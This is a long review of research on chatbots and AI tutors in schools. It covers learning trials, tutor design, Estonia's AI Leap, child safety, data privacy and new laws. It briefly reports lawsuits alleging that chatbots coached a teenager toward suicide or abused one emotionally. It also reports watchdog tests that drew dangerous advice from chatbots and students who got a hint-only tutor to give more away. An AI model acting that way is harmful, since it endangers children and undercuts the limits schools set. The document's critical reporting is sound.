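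To avoid confusing the effects of AI with recovery from the pandemic, the author compared places within the same year and removed any change they all shared. If chatbots had lowered scores equally everywhere, this method would have missed the loss.

The author also accepts that pupils may catch up before an important exam. That would do little to reassure schools, since pupils can cram and pass without having learned much earlier in the year.

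The evidence stops in 2024. The summer dip in ChatGPT use vanished in 2025, probably because people were using it for so many other things that schoolwork no longer stood out. This method therefore can't cover 2025, when RAND's surveys show a sharp rise in pupils' use of AI for schoolwork. The null result is good evidence against a large learning loss that varied with use in the first two years, but it is weak evidence about the effect now.

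### Asking for an explanation or for the essay

An ordinary chatbot can also help. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. Each had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. Half could use AI, with a ChatGPT account already open on their computer. The others could search the web but not use AI.

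The students then took a short test without help. Those who had been allowed AI got about 63.5% right, against 56.3% for the others, a difference of 0.28 SD. A week later they took a longer test and wrote a second essay, both without help or warning. The AI group was still ahead on the test, by 3.9 points (0.21 SD), and its essays were slightly better.

These gains are uncertain. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one on the later test about one time in fifteen. Some students in the AI group also admitted breaking the rules during the first test, and leaving them out cuts the first gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules during the test a week later.

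To see why some students gained more than others, a research assistant read their ChatGPT conversations. Of those who used AI, 61% worked with it, mostly by asking it to explain things, 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. Students who worked with the AI had an advantage on the test of 0.34 SD on the day and 0.24 SD a week later. Students who had the AI do the work handed in essays 1.5 SD better than the control group's on the day, but the essays they wrote alone a week later were no better than the control group's.

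This is the clearest example of the difference between using AI to produce work and using it to learn, but the 9% is only six or seven people. They also chose how to use the chatbot, so they may have cared less about the subject to begin with.

The conditions favoured learning. The students were strong, earned a lottery ticket for each right answer, and had little reason to finish early. With AI, they spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. At home, a pupil who finishes early can stop. The Chinese AI users saved 19 minutes per assignment, and their exam scores suggest that few used that time for extra study.

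The Middlebury students who had no access to AI overestimated how much it would have helped them. They thought it would have raised their later test scores by about 25 points, more than six times the difference that Contractor and Reyes measured.

### Giving up sooner

A pupil who gets used to instant answers might also stop trying when she has to work alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. In the first two, participants worked on fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the solutions, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more to do alone. The third experiment used reading questions.

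| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment was flawed because Liu and colleagues left out anyone who couldn't solve at least three of the first 12 problems. People with an assistant could pass by copying, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they checked everyone's skills beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping became small enough to be due to chance.

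There is fairly consistent evidence that people solve fewer problems after using AI, but weaker evidence that they give up more often. Participants also had little reason to persist, since they earned the same for a skipped question as for a right answer. In that respect, the task was more like unmarked homework than an exam. The session lasted about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or build up over months.

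Lost practice could explain much of the result, even if persistence did not change. The people without an assistant had just worked through a dozen fraction problems themselves, while many of the others had only read the answers.

### Who asks for the answer

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with an assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the people who never had AI. This comparison alone does not show that asking for answers does the harm and asking for hints does none.

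But the 12% who had an assistant and said they didn't use it solved 89%, far more than the people who never had one. They can't have learned anything from an assistant they ignored, so they were probably already more able or more determined, even though the groups had scored similarly on the easy questions at the start. The people who asked for answers may have been less able or less determined.

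Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning*, found a similar problem among 153 undergraduates in a mathematical proof course. For every 100 extra messages a student sent to the course chatbot, her next exam score was about three points lower. Students less confident in their ability also used the chatbot more, so their lower scores may partly reflect difficulties they already had. In the randomised part of the study, students who got early access scored about 2.6 points higher on homework but did no better or worse than other students on the next exam. The chatbot was supposed to give only hints, but students could get more help from it by repeatedly saying they didn't know.

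Experiments can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same AI and randomly assigning how they are steered to use it. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, learners steered towards thinking for themselves scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher on later tests. One was the Turkish trial. Another involved 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England, who studied two texts. Those who took notes understood and remembered more than those who only asked a chatbot, although pupils preferred the chatbot.

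In the other two experiments, steering how learners used the chatbot made no difference to what they knew afterwards. In one, written advice persuaded students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot, but their exam scores didn't improve. How pupils use a chatbot seems to affect what they learn, but teachers can't count on written advice to improve their learning.

### How far the results fit together

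Stanford researchers Walker, Fesler and colleagues published the fullest review of this evidence in November 2026, covering 52 studies that can support claims about cause and effect. They conclude that AI seems better for learning when students use it to understand material than to produce work, but that neither use consistently improves learning. Their review doesn't include the Chinese study or the one based on summer dips.

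| Study | Learners | How they used open AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Turkish high school pupils | In class, for part of a 90-minute session | Exam grades 17% lower |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Chinese pupils in grades 7–12 | As they chose, for months or years | Monthly exam scores 20% lower |
| Rismanchian and colleagues | US students entering college | Probably during practice; not observed | Odds of solving a word problem 25% lower, relative to graph problems |
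| *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* | US high school pupils, by area | As they chose, 2023–24 | No clear change |
| Contractor and Reyes | US undergraduates | Up to 35 supervised minutes | Test scores 0.28 SD higher, then 0.21 SD |
| Liu and colleagues | US adults | About 10 minutes, with solutions loaded | 6 to 17 points fewer problems solved |

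Whether learners used AI to produce work or to learn explains much of this table. They did worse where copying took no effort or where nobody controlled how they spent the time they saved. They did better in a supervised room, with a fixed amount of time and a reward for knowing the subject. Strömberg and colleagues use a similar idea to explain why the loss took six months to build up in China but appeared within one session in Turkey. The Turkish system already contained the homework questions, while the Chinese pupils had to work out how to get a general-purpose chatbot to do their work.

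This doesn't explain every result. In one trial in the Stanford review, college students who immediately got the answer and an explanation learned more than those whose chatbot made them work through hints first. An answer with a good explanation, followed by a fresh attempt, may teach something that an answer alone doesn't. The summer-dip result is also hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the one found in China, unless American pupils were using chatbots much less heavily in 2023 and 2024 or were losing ground at the same rate everywhere.

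For schools, the bigger weakness is who took part in these studies. Of the 52 studies, 42 concern tools that students use themselves, and only 17 of those include school pupils, by a count of the review's summary tables. Most of the 17 tested tutoring software, feedback on writing or specially built chatbots, so there is very little direct evidence on what happens when a school lets pupils use any chatbot they like for homework.

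The evidence is thinnest for young children. The youngest pupils in the summaries whose own use is reported with an age or grade are the fifth-graders in the ALEKS records, and their behaviour hadn't changed. The case for keeping chatbots from seven-year-olds has to rest on extrapolating from older learners, which is plausible but untested.

### A trial that would settle more of the question

Researchers can't keep a control group of teenagers away from chatbots at home, so no trial will compare a year of open use with a year of none. They could compare school policies instead. A large district or a national ministry could use a lottery to assign some schools to open use with regular unaided quizzes, some to a restriction, and some to a supervised tutor. After a year, every pupil would take the same unaided tests in several subjects, and again some months later.

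This design would show head teachers how each rule affects learning when pupils still have phones. Walker and colleagues likewise ask for more research in schools, tests after students lose access to AI, and evidence on whether effects last and carry over to other tasks. A useful trial would also record how long pupils spend on homework and ask a sample of them to share their chats, so that researchers could see whether a policy changed how pupils used AI or only what they said about it.

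To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD, a trial needs about 1,600 pupils in each group, and several times that if researchers assign whole schools, because pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other. The Turkish trial had fewer than a thousand pupils across its three groups. A loss as large as the Chinese one would show up in a much smaller trial, so a district could learn within a year whether its pupils were losing that much.

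## Do tutor-style tools teach better than an open chatbot?

Few researchers have tested whether school pupils learn more from a tutor-style tool than from ChatGPT. Most have compared an AI tutor with a human tutor, written hints, the same software without the AI, or ordinary lessons. A tool can do well in any of these comparisons and still be no better than ChatGPT, so the results don't establish that pupils would learn more if their school replaced ChatGPT with a tutor-style tool.

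### Compared with an ordinary chatbot

The Turkish maths trial is still the strongest evidence for choosing a tutor over an open chatbot. But GPT Tutor's safeguards only prevented harm, and pupils who used it did no better in the exam than pupils without AI.

In Germany, Fütterer and colleagues (2026) found no advantage for a modified chatbot. According to Walker and colleagues, 241 pupils in grades 7 to 9 studied physics or English with a chatbot. Some used standard ChatGPT, while for others the researchers added prompts about why the material was useful or prompts to use good study strategies. Neither addition improved pupils' knowledge, effort or interest, and the strategy prompts made the material seem less relevant.

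Cao and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 American college students online and had GPT-5 comment on their practice tasks. Some students got the right answer and an explanation immediately, while others got encouragement, prompts and hints first. The first group scored higher on a later test, although the second group felt more encouraged and more independent.

Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the help explains these differences. The Turkish tutor used guidance from teachers and withheld answers. In the American trial, the AI wrote the hints and eventually revealed the answer. In the German trial, the added prompts did not change the teaching content. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only three trials, which also differed in pupils' age, subject and length.

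The learners' motives may matter as much. Unlike pupils trying to finish their homework, Cao's volunteers had little reason to copy an answer and skip the explanation. In an hour-long experiment with 122 high school pupils in Belgium and Spain, Blasco and Charisi (2025) found that a chatbot that showed its reasoning step by step improved performance more than one that gave only the solution. Pupils found a version that mainly asked questions more engaging but less helpful than a direct one.

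### Compared with a human tutor

In the Google and Eedi trial, 91 of the 165 pupils got a written hint whenever they got the first question of a unit wrong. The other 74 went into a chat instead. The platform randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM, and a human tutor approved or rewrote every message LearnLM drafted.

When pupils retried a question they had got wrong, 93.0% succeeded after a chat with LearnLM, 91.2% after one with a human tutor and 65.4% after a hint. A better test of learning is the first question of the next unit, which pupils answered before getting any more help. On that question, 66.2% succeeded after a chat with LearnLM, 60.7% after one with a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint.

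The supervised AI, LearnLM, beat written hints by ten points, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Its 5.5-point lead over human tutors is less certain. The 95% credible interval, which very probably contains the true difference, runs from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favour to 12.4 points in the AI's. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better than the human tutors.

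A qualified teacher wrote or supervised every message in the trial, and no pupils used LearnLM unsupervised or an open chatbot. The same tutors worked in both kinds of chat, and some said they had learned new ways of questioning from the AI, which may have narrowed the difference in results. Because each pupil could get either kind of help in each session, the trial also can't show the effect of a term of AI tutoring.

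The result supports having an AI draft messages for a tutor, which could let one tutor help more pupils at once. It is much weaker evidence about a homework tool that pupils use unsupervised in the evening.

### Compared with the same software without AI

Pupils who get an AI tutor often get new practice software along with it, so a gain may come from the practice. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of the two. More than 6,000 middle school pupils in Tennessee had one lesson of maths practice on a platform called NUMI, with videos, exercises and worked solutions. A random half also had an AI tutor, which offered a hint for the first step and talked them through their mistakes. Separately, a random half had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

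A week later the pupils took a four-question test, with two questions on topics they had practised. Without the three-in-a-row rule, the tutor made almost no difference. With the rule, 40.2% of pupils who had the tutor answered the main practised question correctly, compared with 37.0% of those without the tutor.

That gap is uncertain. If the tutor had no effect, chance would still produce a gap this large about 6 or 7% of the time. Oreopoulos and colleagues call it "suggestive", although Walker and colleagues describe the gain as significant. The broader measure, covering all the practised questions, showed no clear gain. Still, practice without the tutor or the rule raised scores on the same kind of question by only about 4.3 points, so three more points would be worthwhile if the effect is real.

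The rule gives pupils a reason to listen to the tutor, because a wrong answer resets their count to zero. A pupil who clicks through an explanation still has to solve the next problem alone. Among pupils under the rule, those with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to answer correctly straight after a mistake. But they took almost three minutes longer to get back to a right answer, so they reached fewer of the later exercises before the lesson ended.

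The rule did not improve learning without the tutor. It raised the share of pupils who got three answers right in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but these pupils did no better a week later. A teacher who sees "mastered" on a dashboard should therefore still set a quiz.

### The order of the practice problems

There is stronger evidence for giving pupils practice problems in a better order. Chung, Zhang and colleagues ran a five-month programming course in ten high schools in Taipei (*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). All the pupils had the same AI tutor, which avoided giving answers until they had made a serious effort. Half the pupils worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, and software chose the next problem for the other half.

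The software estimated each pupil's starting level, how fast she was learning and how far she was likely to get. It updated these estimates from her attempts and her conversations with the tutor, giving more weight to questions about what a line of code does than to requests for the answer. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems and picked the next difficulty level from the most promising one.

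Pupils with the personalised order scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam without devices, which would move a pupil from the middle of the group to ahead of about 56% of it. Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while pupils who already knew some programming gained almost nothing.

Chung and colleagues equate 0.15 SD with six to nine months of schooling, which is probably too generous. They divide it by the 0.2 to 0.3 SD that pupils in strong school systems gain in a year on broad measures of skill. But their exam covered only this course, and it is easier to raise scores on such exams. Pupils who got problems in a personalised order did no more of them than the others but spent longer on them, and that extra effort seems to account for the gain. Since both groups had the same chatbot, the trial can't show whether the chatbot itself helped.

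### Compared with ordinary lessons

The largest gains come from trials that compared the AI tool with pupils' usual lessons. In Sierra Leone, Google and the education group Fab AI tested Gemini's Guided Learning with 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8. For eight weeks, teachers used it in half their maths lessons, setting the objectives, having pupils work in pairs and leading class discussions. Walker and colleagues report that scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with standard lessons, enough to move a middle-ranking pupil ahead of about 60% of the others.

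Part of that gain may come from the pair work, the clearer objectives or the novelty. Pupils who were already better at maths gained more, the reverse of what happened in Taipei, so a tool like this could widen the gap within a class.

Extra teaching time can also inflate the results. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, cite gains of about 0.36 SD in eleven Ghanaian schools, where pupils had two extra sessions a week with a maths tutor on WhatsApp. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* cites a World Bank study of an after-school programme in Nigeria, by De Simone and colleagues (2025), as evidence that generative AI can teach effectively. Pupils who stay after school get more teaching than those who go home, so comparing them measures the effect of the extra hours as well as the AI. These results are most relevant where pupils would otherwise get no extra help.

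There is less evidence on reading and writing. Schechter and colleagues (2025) studied 2,045 American sixth-graders who used Coursemojo, an AI tool for reading and writing lessons. Users scored about eight points higher on Tennessee's state English test than pupils with standard lessons. In a second study, users did better on a state test but no differently on a separate reading assessment. Neither study assigned pupils at random.

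In the longest trial, Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Within each school, they randomly chose which grades would use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in daily maths sessions for pupils who had fallen behind. The other grades kept their usual mix of teacher-led practice and other maths software.

The grades with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 SD in the first school year, rising to 0.08 SD in the second. Those averages include pupils who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions and no longer used the program. The estimated gain for a pupil who took part for the whole second year was 0.14 SD, the figure Khan stresses in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*.

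Khan is right that the larger figure describes a pupil who takes part. But neither figure isolates the AI's effect, and earlier estimates for Khan Academy without Khanmigo imply similar gains per hour of practice. At about $15 per pupil a year, the programme may still be good value. Human tutoring produces gains of around 0.3 SD on average, but the most intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per pupil.

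| Trial | Learners | What the tutor was compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Turkish high school pupils | An open chatbot; ordinary resources | Better than the chatbot; about level with ordinary resources |
| Fütterer and colleagues | 241 German pupils | Standard ChatGPT | No gain |
| Cao and colleagues | 199 US college students | Immediate answers with explanations | Lower scores |
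| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | 165 UK pupils | Written hints; human tutors | 10 points higher than hints; perhaps 5.5 higher than human tutors |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | More than 6,000 US middle school pupils | The same software without AI | Perhaps 3 points higher on one question, with the three-in-a-row rule |
| Chung and colleagues | 770 Taiwanese high school pupils | The same tutor with problems in a fixed order | 0.15 SD higher |
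| Google and Fab AI | 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone | Standard lessons | 0.258 SD higher |
| Oreopoulos and Low | US middle school pupils behind in maths | Usual remedial sessions | 0.06 to 0.08 SD higher |

### How much pupils use a tutor when they have the choice

The Tennessee pupils had to attend the Khanmigo sessions, but they could choose whether to talk to the tutor. Almost all (96%) tried it at least once. After that, the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days she practised, and messaged it in only 17% of exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word replies or clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

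In January 2026 Khan Academy made its tutor's chat window open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils wrote to the tutor. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen pupil but "most students don't use it that way".

Younger children used an AI reading tutor even less. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) studied pupils in grades 1 to 5 in two American school districts. Schools were supposed to give them at least two half-hour sessions a week. Among pupils working alone, 61% in one district and 53% in the other ever opened the program. Including those who never opened it, these pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, while the supplier recommends 30.

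Other pupils worked in small groups with a person who encouraged them but didn't teach reading. They used the program for one to four minutes more each week, but their reading scores did not improve. The pupils who used it were more likely to already be high achievers and less likely to receive special education.

NUMI's pupils used their tutor more because it stepped in after a mistake without being asked. About 42% of those under the three-in-a-row rule typed at least one real message about the maths. But they were in a supervised lesson with nothing else to do, whereas a pupil at home can close the tab when the tutor interrupts.

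### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia has tried a tutor-style tool on a national scale through its AI Leap programme. According to a case study that Apolitical, a network for public servants, wrote with AI assistance, the pilot year covered all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 4,900 teachers and 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11. The budget was €4 million, half from the state and half from private partners.

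From August 2025, Estonian teachers had free premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and schools set up groups where teachers compared what worked in their subjects. The Ministry of Education and Research had planned for pupils to start in September 2025, but schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching until parliament changed the law in December. Pupils got their app, ITI, in late January 2026.

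If a pupil asks the Estonian app ITI for an essay on the Greek gods, it first asks what the essay is for and whether she is short of time. Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for its behaviour, such as prompting pupils to catch their own mistakes and explain their reasoning, and developers adjust the app when it doesn't meet them. In GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Ivo Visak, who runs the AI Leap Foundation, compared the work to "building a plane while it's flying".

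By March, 7,700 pupils had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week. Those weekly users were fewer than one in five of the pupils the app was meant for, though pupils had had access for only about two months and the programme says it isn't trying to raise use for its own sake. Schools varied widely. *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, describes 33 interviews at five schools between February and April. In some schools, people didn't know how to create an account or change a password.

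Teachers took to AI much faster. In the programme's spring survey, 95% of nearly 800 teachers had used it in their work, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026). Teachers who estimated their time savings reported an average of 1.8 hours a week, according to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a report by OpenAI. ITI did worse, with a satisfaction score of 3.07 out of 5 and a net promoter score of −27.5 on a scale from −100 to 100.

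Only 182 people gave those ratings. The Brookings article on going slow attributes the score to pupils, but the Korean summary lists it beside the teacher survey without identifying the raters. If they were pupils, they were about 2% of those with accounts and may have been the ones with the strongest opinions.

Although 73.4% of teachers saw good work that pupils couldn't explain, fewer than one in five pupils used ITI each week, so most of that work probably came from somewhere else. The figure therefore can't be used to judge the app, but it is still a reason to check pupils' understanding.

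Surveys of this kind can't measure learning because they don't test what pupils know. Adding test scores doesn't by itself show whether chatbots affect learning. In PISA, pupils who said they used chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science than those who didn't, but Andreas Schleicher, who directs the OECD's education work, warned that this doesn't show chatbots caused the gap. OpenAI accepts that account activations, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and it advises governments to require independent evaluations that suppliers cannot refuse.

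The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial in Estonia with Stanford University and OpenAI, using standardised tests and pupils' chat logs. Results are due by the end of 2026, but OpenAI's November report contained none. Eurydice, the EU's education information network, reported in November that Estonia was extending AI Leap across general and vocational education in 2026–27. If the trial finds no benefit, many more schools will already have the tool.

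### Which design features have evidence behind them

Choosing the next problem to suit the pupil has the strongest evidence, though it comes from a single course. Requiring several correct answers in a row seems to work only if the pupil also gets good help after each mistake, and the evidence for that combination is tentative.

Suppliers advertise withholding the answer more than any other feature, but the evidence for it is mixed. Withholding answers helped protect Turkish pupils from harm, but the American college students learned more when they got answers with explanations. Developers can make a tutor give less away. According to *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026), Khanmigo gave away the final answer 85.5% less often after Khan Academy's engineers changed the instructions for a program that checks the maths behind its replies. The engineers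 measured the tutor's behaviour, and nobody has shown that the change improved pupils' learning.

Giving pupils advice has worked poorly in the German trial and elsewhere. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment at Nottingham in which university students who learned some Esperanto with ChatGPT and written guidance did no better than those who had only a web browser.

The evidence on timing also comes mostly from universities and offers schools little guidance. In Walker and colleagues' summaries, German students who had to wait ten minutes before using a chatbot learned less than those who could use it immediately, and American programming students did equally well whether the tutor offered help unprompted or only when asked.

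It makes sense for a tutor to follow the class's own method, work from a teacher's list of common mistakes and give the teacher a log, but no trial has tested any of these features alone. The effect of having a human approve each message is also untested, because the LearnLM trial had no unsupervised group for comparison.

### The trial that is missing

No published trial has compared a supervised tutor with an ordinary chatbot for real homework over several months. In the Turkish and German trials, researchers chose which tool each pupil used. At home, pupils can use both, so the tutor's value depends partly on how often they choose it over ChatGPT.

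To compare the two, researchers could randomly assign classes to use a tutor set up by their teachers, whatever chatbot they like, or the same practice problems without a tutor. Every class would have the same homework and the same unaided tests. Without the third group, researchers couldn't tell whether a good result came from the tutor or from better worksheets. They should count every pupil's results with her original class, even if she never opens the tutor, since a school will be paying for her too.

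Low use would make the benefit hard to detect. Suppose only a third of pupils use the tutor, and it raises their scores by 0.2 SD. The average gain across all pupils given access is then about 0.07 SD, and detecting it would take at least 3,600 pupils in each group. Estonia has enough upper secondary pupils for a trial of that size. Its current trial will be most useful to other countries if it compares ITI with the chatbots pupils already use, and if the results include pupils who had access to ITI but didn't use it.

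## Are chatbots safe for children to use at school?

Parents who want chatbots out of schools worry about safety as well as learning. They fear that a chatbot might give a child harmful or false content, that the child might come to rely on it emotionally, or that a company might misuse the child's data. The most serious recorded harms come from private use at home, but data misuse has occurred in software that schools chose themselves.

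### Harmful and false content

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him in planning his death (Fortune, 2025). According to their complaint, he first used ChatGPT for help with schoolwork and only later confided in it. OpenAI has denied responsibility. A pupil who starts using a chatbot for homework can therefore end up turning to it in a personal crisis.

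Watchdog groups have also got chatbots to give dangerous advice to testers posing as children. These tests show that chatbots can give such advice, but they do not measure how often pupils receive it. The results also become outdated quickly. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to teenagers in distress, and Meta said it was blocking its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide and disordered eating with teenagers.

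False content is a more common problem in schoolwork. The supervised maths tutor in the Google and Eedi trial made very few factual errors, but an open chatbot answering a history question has no notes on the likely mistakes. A wrong date in an essay does little damage because a teacher will probably correct it, but a wrong answer about medicine is more serious, and a pupil is less likely to show it to anyone.

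### Emotional reliance

A Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after her teenage son died by suicide. She described his relationship with a chatbot as emotionally and sexually abusive. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes a Colorado girl who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Single cases can't show how much a chatbot contributed, because unhappy teenagers may be both more likely to confide in one and already at higher risk of suicide. The cases were serious enough for the US Federal Trade Commission to open an inquiry into chatbots as companions.

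Common Sense Media says that three in four American teenagers use AI companions and that these products are not safe for anyone under 18. New York has banned companion chatbots from its schools. The safety judgement doesn't apply to a chatbot that only tutors pupils in maths. ChatGPT and Gemini fall in between, since a teenager can use either one for algebra or for companionship.

The concerns about using chatbots for schoolwork are much milder. Brookings reports that pupils in Estonia liked having a source of help that didn't judge them, but worried about talking to their teachers less and getting less practice at solving problems together. A pupil who asks an app about chemistry isn't emotionally dependent on it, but if she stops going to her teacher, she loses contact with one of the adults most likely to notice if something is wrong.

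### What school software does with pupils' data

The best evidence on privacy comes from Utah, where the state school board worked with researchers to check what data school software collects. Keith, Giboney and colleagues chose 100 of the more than 3,000 apps in use for *Utah EdTech App Data Collection and Sharing* (2025). Testers posed as pupils under 13, used each app for 15 to 20 minutes and recorded what data it sent and where.

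For 85 apps, the researchers could compare the results with a signed agreement listing the data the supplier was allowed to collect. Of these apps, 44 (52%) collected at least one item that the agreement didn't allow, and 11 (13%) passed such an item to another company. The researchers also found that 36% of apps sent data to advertisers, including one that sent it to 54 advertisers.

Many of the breaches behind the 52% figure were less serious than it suggests. In 18 of the 44 cases, the app collected only one item of data that its agreement didn't list, and the researchers accept that some suppliers may have ticked the wrong boxes. A few agreements listed no data at all, so anything the app collected counted as a violation. The researchers contacted 36 suppliers, and 20 said their pupil or education versions carried no advertising or no targeted advertising. The researchers couldn't tell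 whether schools were using those versions.

The audit covered school apps in general, not AI chatbots, so it can't show that chatbots leak pupils' data. It does show that a signed agreement is poor evidence of what a program does. That matters more for a chatbot than for a typing game, because a pupil may tell a chatbot about her parents' divorce while asking for help with an essay. Utah has since tightened its law. Since 1 July 2026, schools there have had to end a contract if the supplier doesn't fix a privacy violation after a warning, according to Malwarebytes' *Popular school apps may be sharing student data with advertisers*.

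The Los Angeles school district launched a chatbot called Ed for pupils and parents in March 2024, but later abandoned it. The supplier, a start-up called AllHere, ran out of money within months of the launch. A former AllHere engineer alleged that the software had sent pupils' personal details to outside companies that didn't need them, though his allegation doesn't prove that anyone misused the data. A district that gives pupils' records to a young company also needs to know who will hold them if the company fails.

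### Age limits and how companies check them

The usual minimum age for using chatbots is 13, but there are exceptions. Anthropic's consumer terms have required Claude users to be at least 18, while Google lets pupils under 13 use Gemini through school accounts.

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of its protections. In January 2026 it began predicting which ChatGPT users were under 18 (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). In August it launched a separate version for 13- to 17-year-olds (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Under the company's rules, this version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It reminds teenagers to take breaks and can steer them to study mode if they seem to be avoiding an assignment.

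The headline of Ortutay (2026), *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*, is stronger than OpenAI's own claim. The company says its safeguards are meant to reduce exposure to harmful content.

A teenager who gives her real age automatically gets the teen version of ChatGPT. For everyone else, ChatGPT estimates age from signals such as the topics they discuss, the times of day they log on and how long the account has existed. An adult mistaken for a teenager can prove her age with a live selfie or an identity document through Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

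OpenAI admits that its age prediction is "not perfect", and some errors are less likely to be corrected than others. A 19-year-old wrongly given the teen version can show her passport, but a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult has no reason to complain. The system also only separates users under 18 from adults, so an eleven-year-old who claims to be 14 would probably get the teen version rather than be refused access.

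Parents with a linked account can set quiet hours and receive alerts in a few high-risk situations, but they can't read the chats. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) lists parents' lack of access to the chats among the remaining gaps. Schools can often see more, since some school products let staff read the chats. Schools also already know every pupil's date of birth.

### What the law covers

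Stan (2026) points out in *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did* that the European Union's AI Act does more about AI that judges pupils than about AI that pupils use. The Act classes software as high-risk if it decides admissions, evaluates learning or monitors tests for cheating. A chatbot that writes a pupil's homework isn't on that list, but a tutoring tool that assesses the pupil's level might be, so the Act could regulate the supervised tutor more strictly than the open chatbot. The Act does ban AI that exploits age-related vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm.

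Under Italy's Law 132 of 2025, children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI, while those from 14 to 17 can consent for themselves if the company clearly explains what it does with their data. The rule isn't limited to companion chatbots, so as written it applies to schoolwork too.

In the United States, the main federal protections are privacy laws much older than chatbots. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13, but schools can consent on the parents' behalf. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets suppliers use pupils' records only for the purposes in their agreement with the school. The Utah audit showed that suppliers don't always comply.

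Congress has been slower to act on chatbots. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117, but left out the duty of care that senators consider essential, according to Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee then advanced four bills of its own, which also cover chatbots.

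New York's legislature voted in June 2026 to bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). In September, California enacted Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law and that its main duties begin in July 2027.

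Adam's Law, whose full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), limits a child's chatbot use to one hour per session and two hours a day by default. It also turns off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and bars companies from selling children's data. Companies must take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from flirting with children, flattering them excessively or encouraging them to rely on chatbots for emotional support. If a company detects a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must alert a linked parent or connect the child to a crisis line. Families can sue over actual harm.

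The California law applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines broadly. According to FKKS's *California Enacts Landmark Age Verification, Social Media Warning, and AI Chatbot Safety*, a chatbot counts as one if it gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". ChatGPT probably qualifies, whatever a pupil uses it for. The law exempts chatbots that colleges provide solely for educational settings, but it has no such exemption for schools.

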